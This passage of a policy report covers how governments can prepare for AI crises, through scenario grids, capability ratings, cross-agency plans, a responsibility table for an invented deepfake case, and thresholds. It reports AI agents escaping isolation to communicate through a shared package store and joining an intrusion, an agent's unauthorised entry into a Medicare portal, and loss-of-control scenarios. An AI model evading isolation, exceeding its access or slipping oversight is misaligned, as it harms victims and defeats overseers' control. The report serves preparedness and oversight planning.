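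The exercises are good evidence that experienced officials can get stuck on this question, but weaker evidence about how much thresholds would help, because no group played the same crisis with thresholds in place. RAND's American researchers have shown that repeating a scenario is practical. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario with a simulated committee of the president's top security advisers. A government could test thresholds by giving half its groups a list of triggers and comparing how long groups with and without the list took to act.

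### Choosing scenarios with a grid

Planning for a single scenario prepares officials only for that crisis. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that governments should plan around what they must be able to do across many different crises, rather than mainly for the most likely threats.

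Their method starts with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three questions with two possible answers each and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers, which gives up to eight scenarios per class. If several scenarios fit the same combination, they use the most severe.

For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The grid below uses a real incident where one fits and an invented one elsewhere.

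| Intended? | Access to the AI | Human approval? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Concentrated | Yes | The espionage campaign that used Claude, in which people approved the break-ins |
| Yes | Concentrated | No | Criminals set one company's agents loose on a bank |
| Yes | Widespread | Yes | The fake energy minister and the false drivers |
| Yes | Widespread | No | A downloaded model attacks hospitals by itself |
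| No | Concentrated | Yes | An official approves an AI tool's faulty repair, and a payment system fails |
| No | Concentrated | No | OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal |
| No | Widespread | Yes | Thousands of programmers accept the same insecure AI-written code |
| No | Widespread | No | Many companies' agents overload a tax website on deadline day |

A government that planned only for espionage would have missed the cases in the bottom half of the table. The United States made a similar mistake when it devoted 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios to terrorism, which skewed its list of needed capabilities.

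The grid makes such biases easier to see, but people still have to choose the questions. None of the six questions that Mengesha and colleagues draw on covers whether the attacker is foreign or domestic, although many agencies' powers depend on the answer. A government looking for gaps between its agencies should add that question.

### Rating what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off a model that people are already using. They list 65 capabilities. For each scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions:

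1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

They then rate the capability's effect as negligible, partial or major, and its side effects as low, significant or severe. Ordering a company to cut off access to its model might have a major effect while criminals depend on that company, but would have a negligible one once they had downloaded an equally good model, as in the second turn of RAND's exercise.

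A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It meets a need, has at least a partial effect, and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It has a major effect and no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It has at least a partial effect and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It has at least a partial effect and nothing can replace it |
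| Worst-case | It passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

Mobilising institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules, but not under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met that rule in only 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), compared with 32% (about nine) for cutting off a deployed model. This is plausible because a meeting does not itself stop an AI system, though it may lead to the order to stop it.

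Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise governments to assign a lead institution to each class of crisis, and if possible a particular office within it. They also want governments to check which contacts they already have with AI companies and allies. Both steps take few resources and do not require agreement on which crisis is most likely.

The ranking rests on very little evidence. The team did the rating itself, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, and calls the numbers illustrative. Raters also assume that whatever a capability hands over to is already in place, which makes coordination look more useful than it may be. Coordinating a decision to cut off a model would achieve much less in a country where nobody has the power to do it.

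That matters most for loss of control. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had prepared 11 of them might still fail. The method also doesn't include thresholds for when to act, so governments have to set those separately.

### Fitting different organisations' plans together

The team's advice on lead institutions covers government, but companies hold much of the information and control the AI systems. RAND's work on loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, assigns tasks to both. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They divide the preparation into three stages:

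- **Detection:** Governments and developers agree on what loss of control means and how to recognise it.
- **Escalation:** Developers write down who must be told and when, and train staff regularly. Governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm.
- **Containment:** Developers prepare measures that they can apply quickly and adapt. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and containment could fail if the AI has already gained control of significant resources.

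The plan depends heavily on developers noticing the problem. A government also needs a way to start its response when a victim reports the harm first, or when the developer is unsure what its model has done.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) proposes a registry that would let organisations compare their plans. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file their planned actions, what would trigger them, and what resources they had set aside.

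The authority could then find incompatible plans. For example, a hospital might expect its cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent, while the provider plans to wait for a police request. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but the agent would keep running if both were followed.

Other fields already agree on some of this in advance. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for describing accidents. Companies may resist a registry because publishing a trigger leaves them less free to change their minds. Mengesha suggests requiring them to post a bond, which they lose if their own trigger is met and they fail to act. Mengesha was also lead author on the study that rated coordination highly, so the two papers do not support each other independently.

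Disaster research also offers a case for a coordinating authority. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines two incidents in which OpenAI's agents found unauthorised ways to communicate. In one, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into another organisation. Outside investigators wrote the fullest account, but they worked on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information.

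Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, previously argued that large cyberattacks on states need a designated coordinating authority. He now proposes the same structure for AI incidents, with a common definition of what to report, requirements to preserve evidence, and agreed terms for independent investigators. The evidence provisions are useful because a lead agency may otherwise have to ask the company under investigation what evidence the agency is allowed to see.

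His practical precedent is a joint procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders developed for using social media in disasters. In a cross-border exercise he ran, a team that used social media found 95% of simulated casualties, while a team using only conventional methods found 86%. Those percentages would fit 21 and 19 people out of 22, so the difference may be just two people. The exercise also tested a way of communicating rather than an authority, so it supports his proposal only indirectly.

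### China's national emergency plan

China is often cited as the country that has gone furthest. Its February 2025 national emergency plan, reprinted by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), lists AI security among the many things that authorities should monitor, such as the weather, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity. The plan does not include AI security in the types of emergency it defines. This is more limited than the description in The Strategist, which wrote that the plan listed AI security "alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster".

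The plan names lead bodies for the emergencies it defines. The health commission handles public health, the Ministry of Public Security handles major threats to social order, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office coordinates incidents involving networks, data or information security. The response to an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems would therefore have a clear lead. The plan names no lead body for AI incidents as such, though national leaders can set up a special command for any exceptionally serious emergency.

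Three of its general rules would be useful elsewhere:

- Officials must immediately report an event that could become a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the formal threshold.
- They should raise the response level decisively for unlikely but very dangerous events.
- They can be held responsible for failing to update their plans or hold regular drills.

The early-reporting rule would have helped in the Medicare case, where the breach looked like a weakness that staff were already fixing. A democratic government could adopt all three rules without copying the Communist Party's command over other institutions.

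China added more detail in September 2025, when a standards committee issued guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guidelines set four levels of severity. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, set escalation procedures, hold drills and notify regulators of significant incidents.

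The guidelines do not mention loss of control, and they are written for companies and do not divide work between ministries. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes China's preventive measures as underdeveloped and calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to the precautions they will take if a model has them.

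### A responsibility table for the fake minister

The invented case of the fake energy minister shows what a finished plan might contain. Deadlines run from 18:20, when the press officer first sees the video, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Decision | Decider | Consulted | Legal power | Deadline | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads tonight | Duty officer, prime minister's office | Energy ministry, cyber agency | Prime minister's authority over ministries | 15 minutes | The cyber agency leads until told otherwise |
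| Tell the public there is no rationing | Senior duty official, energy ministry | Minister, fuel companies | None needed | 30 minutes | The prime minister's office makes the statement |
| Recover the account and ask for the video's removal | Duty officer, cyber agency | Platform, energy ministry | The ministry's consent and the platform's rules | Contact the platform within 1 hour | The prime minister's office calls the platform's managers |
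| Search the rented server | Police duty commander | Cyber agency, prosecutors | Court order from a judge on call | 2 hours after tracing the server | Ask the hosting company to preserve the data |
| Share the ally's report | Duty head, intelligence service | The ally | Agreement with the ally | Ask within 30 minutes | Share a summary that the ally has cleared |
| Limit fuel sales | Energy minister | Fuel companies, police | Fuel emergency law | 1 hour after a tenth of stations run dry | Companies set voluntary limits |
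| Publicly accuse a foreign state | Prime minister | Intelligence service, police, foreign ministry | Government's power over foreign relations | None | Say that the investigation continues |
| Make the AI company close the accounts and keep its records | Nobody | Cyber agency, police | None | None | Ask the company to do it voluntarily |

Under these deadlines, the public would learn by 18:50, instead of 23:00, that the video was fake. The statement would have to go out through broadcasters and the prime minister's own account, because the attacker still controlled the ministry's account.

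The cyber agency would start at 18:35 and, working at the same speed as before, trace the server by 20:35. The police would have their court order by 22:35. If the intelligence service could also share a summary that night, the government could explain the whole operation at about 01:00, 11 hours earlier than without a plan. If the service had to wait nine hours for the ally's permission, as it did before, the explanation would come at about 06:20. The plan saves no time if the press officer still calls the IT help desk, so the people likely to notice an incident first all need the duty officer's number.

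The last row has no decider because no law in the invented country lets anyone give the AI company that order. Better planning can reveal this gap, but parliament would have to pass a law to close it. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, suggests emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions. They could let officials demand data quickly or restrict an AI system temporarily, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. A power over accounts might also expire after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it, so that a false alarm could not lead to a permanent restriction.

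Accusing a foreign state has no deadline because nobody has to name one before telling drivers that they can buy petrol on Saturday.

### Thresholds and deputies

*Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends that governments and companies agree on how to determine that a significant incident has occurred and that joint plans should start. A threshold for starting those plans works best if a duty officer can check whether it has been met, even at night and without knowing who the attacker is.

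An incident that meets a lower threshold could trigger a short call between agencies, and one that meets a higher threshold could bring in ministers. The hijacking of any official government account or an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a government system would meet the lower threshold. Ministers might meet if an incident threatened lives or disrupted an essential service in more than one region. Officials should also be free to escalate an incident that worries them but meets neither threshold.

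The threshold for calls can be low because they take little staff time. If one person from each of six agencies joined a 15-minute call 50 times a year, the calls would take 75 hours of staff time. Calling ministers 50 times a year would be harder to justify.

Deputies need the same legal authority as the people they replace. Suppose each of the seven deciders in the table has an 80% chance of being reachable on a Friday evening, independently of the others.

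| People able to take each decision | Chance that one particular decision has someone available | Chance that all seven do |
|---|---|---|
| Decider only | 80% | 21% |
| Decider and one deputy | 96% | 75% |
| Decider and two deputies | 99.2% | 95% |

The real figures will be worse if the decider and deputy attend the same conference or go away for the same holiday. A duty rota avoids much of this problem by requiring one of them to stay available.

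### Judging a rehearsal

An exercise should test the arrangements as well as give officials something useful to discuss. Observers can time some parts of the response and compare the results from year to year. The last column applies these measures to the invented case, in which there was no plan.

| Measure | How observers check it | Result without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a named lead | Call each agency separately until all give the same name | No agreed lead before the joint call, 15 hours after the first alert |
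| Time until the last relevant agency knows | Record when each agency receives the main facts | About 15 hours, when the intelligence service learned of the server |
| Time to a correct public statement | Record when the public first hears that the video is fake | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Decisions lacking a legal owner | Ask each decider to point to the law that allows the action | At least one, the order to the AI company |
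| Decisions that stop when one person is missing | Remove each decider in turn and call the deputy | Not tested |

The same measures can be used after real incidents. In the Medicare case, central bodies learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. That delay would be a useful baseline for an Australian exercise that began with a similar email.

Speed can be misleading because agencies might quickly agree on the wrong lead agency. Organisers should change the crisis partway through, as RAND did, and see whether the lead agency notices that other expertise is now needed. They should also hold some exercises without warning, because officials who have prepared for a scheduled session may answer the phone faster than they would on a Friday night.

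### How plans fail

Old scenarios can keep shaping a plan after the threats have changed. Mengesha and colleagues note that American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s still influenced the country's list of capabilities long afterwards. They recommend reviewing scenarios when agreed warning signs appear. The release of a powerful open-weight model could be one such sign, because a plan that relies on a company's cooperation may stop working the day it is released. Officials have time to rehearse only a few scenarios, so adding one for every new worry would not work.

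Staff turnover can leave a plan in the hands of people who never rehearsed it. Suppose a plan relies on seven deciders and seven deputies, and 30% of them change jobs each year. About four of the 14 would be new after one year and seven after two, so with an exercise every other year, half the team would be unrehearsed by the time of the next one. Assigning decisions to posts rather than named people keeps the plan valid, but new people still have to learn what to do. A short call with each new decider in their first week would help more than waiting for the next large exercise.

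People may also dispute whether an incident has crossed a threshold. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Precise thresholds reduce that uncertainty, but officials may still have reasons to deny that one has been reached. In RAND's scenario, declaring a crisis meant admitting that the government had funded a dangerous model. The ministry that paid for the model should therefore not be the only one that can declare a crisis. Any agency in the plan could be allowed to start the first call, and the prime minister's office could decide later whether to continue.

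Finally, organisations may write plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* offers a template for operators of essential American services, which makes a plan easier to write but also easier to copy without much thought. China's penalties for skipping drills could have a similar effect, because a local official can avoid blame by holding an easy one. Mengesha warns that filed plans may create false confidence. An inspector could test a plan by choosing one line at random, calling the deputy named there at an inconvenient hour, and asking them to show that they can carry it out.
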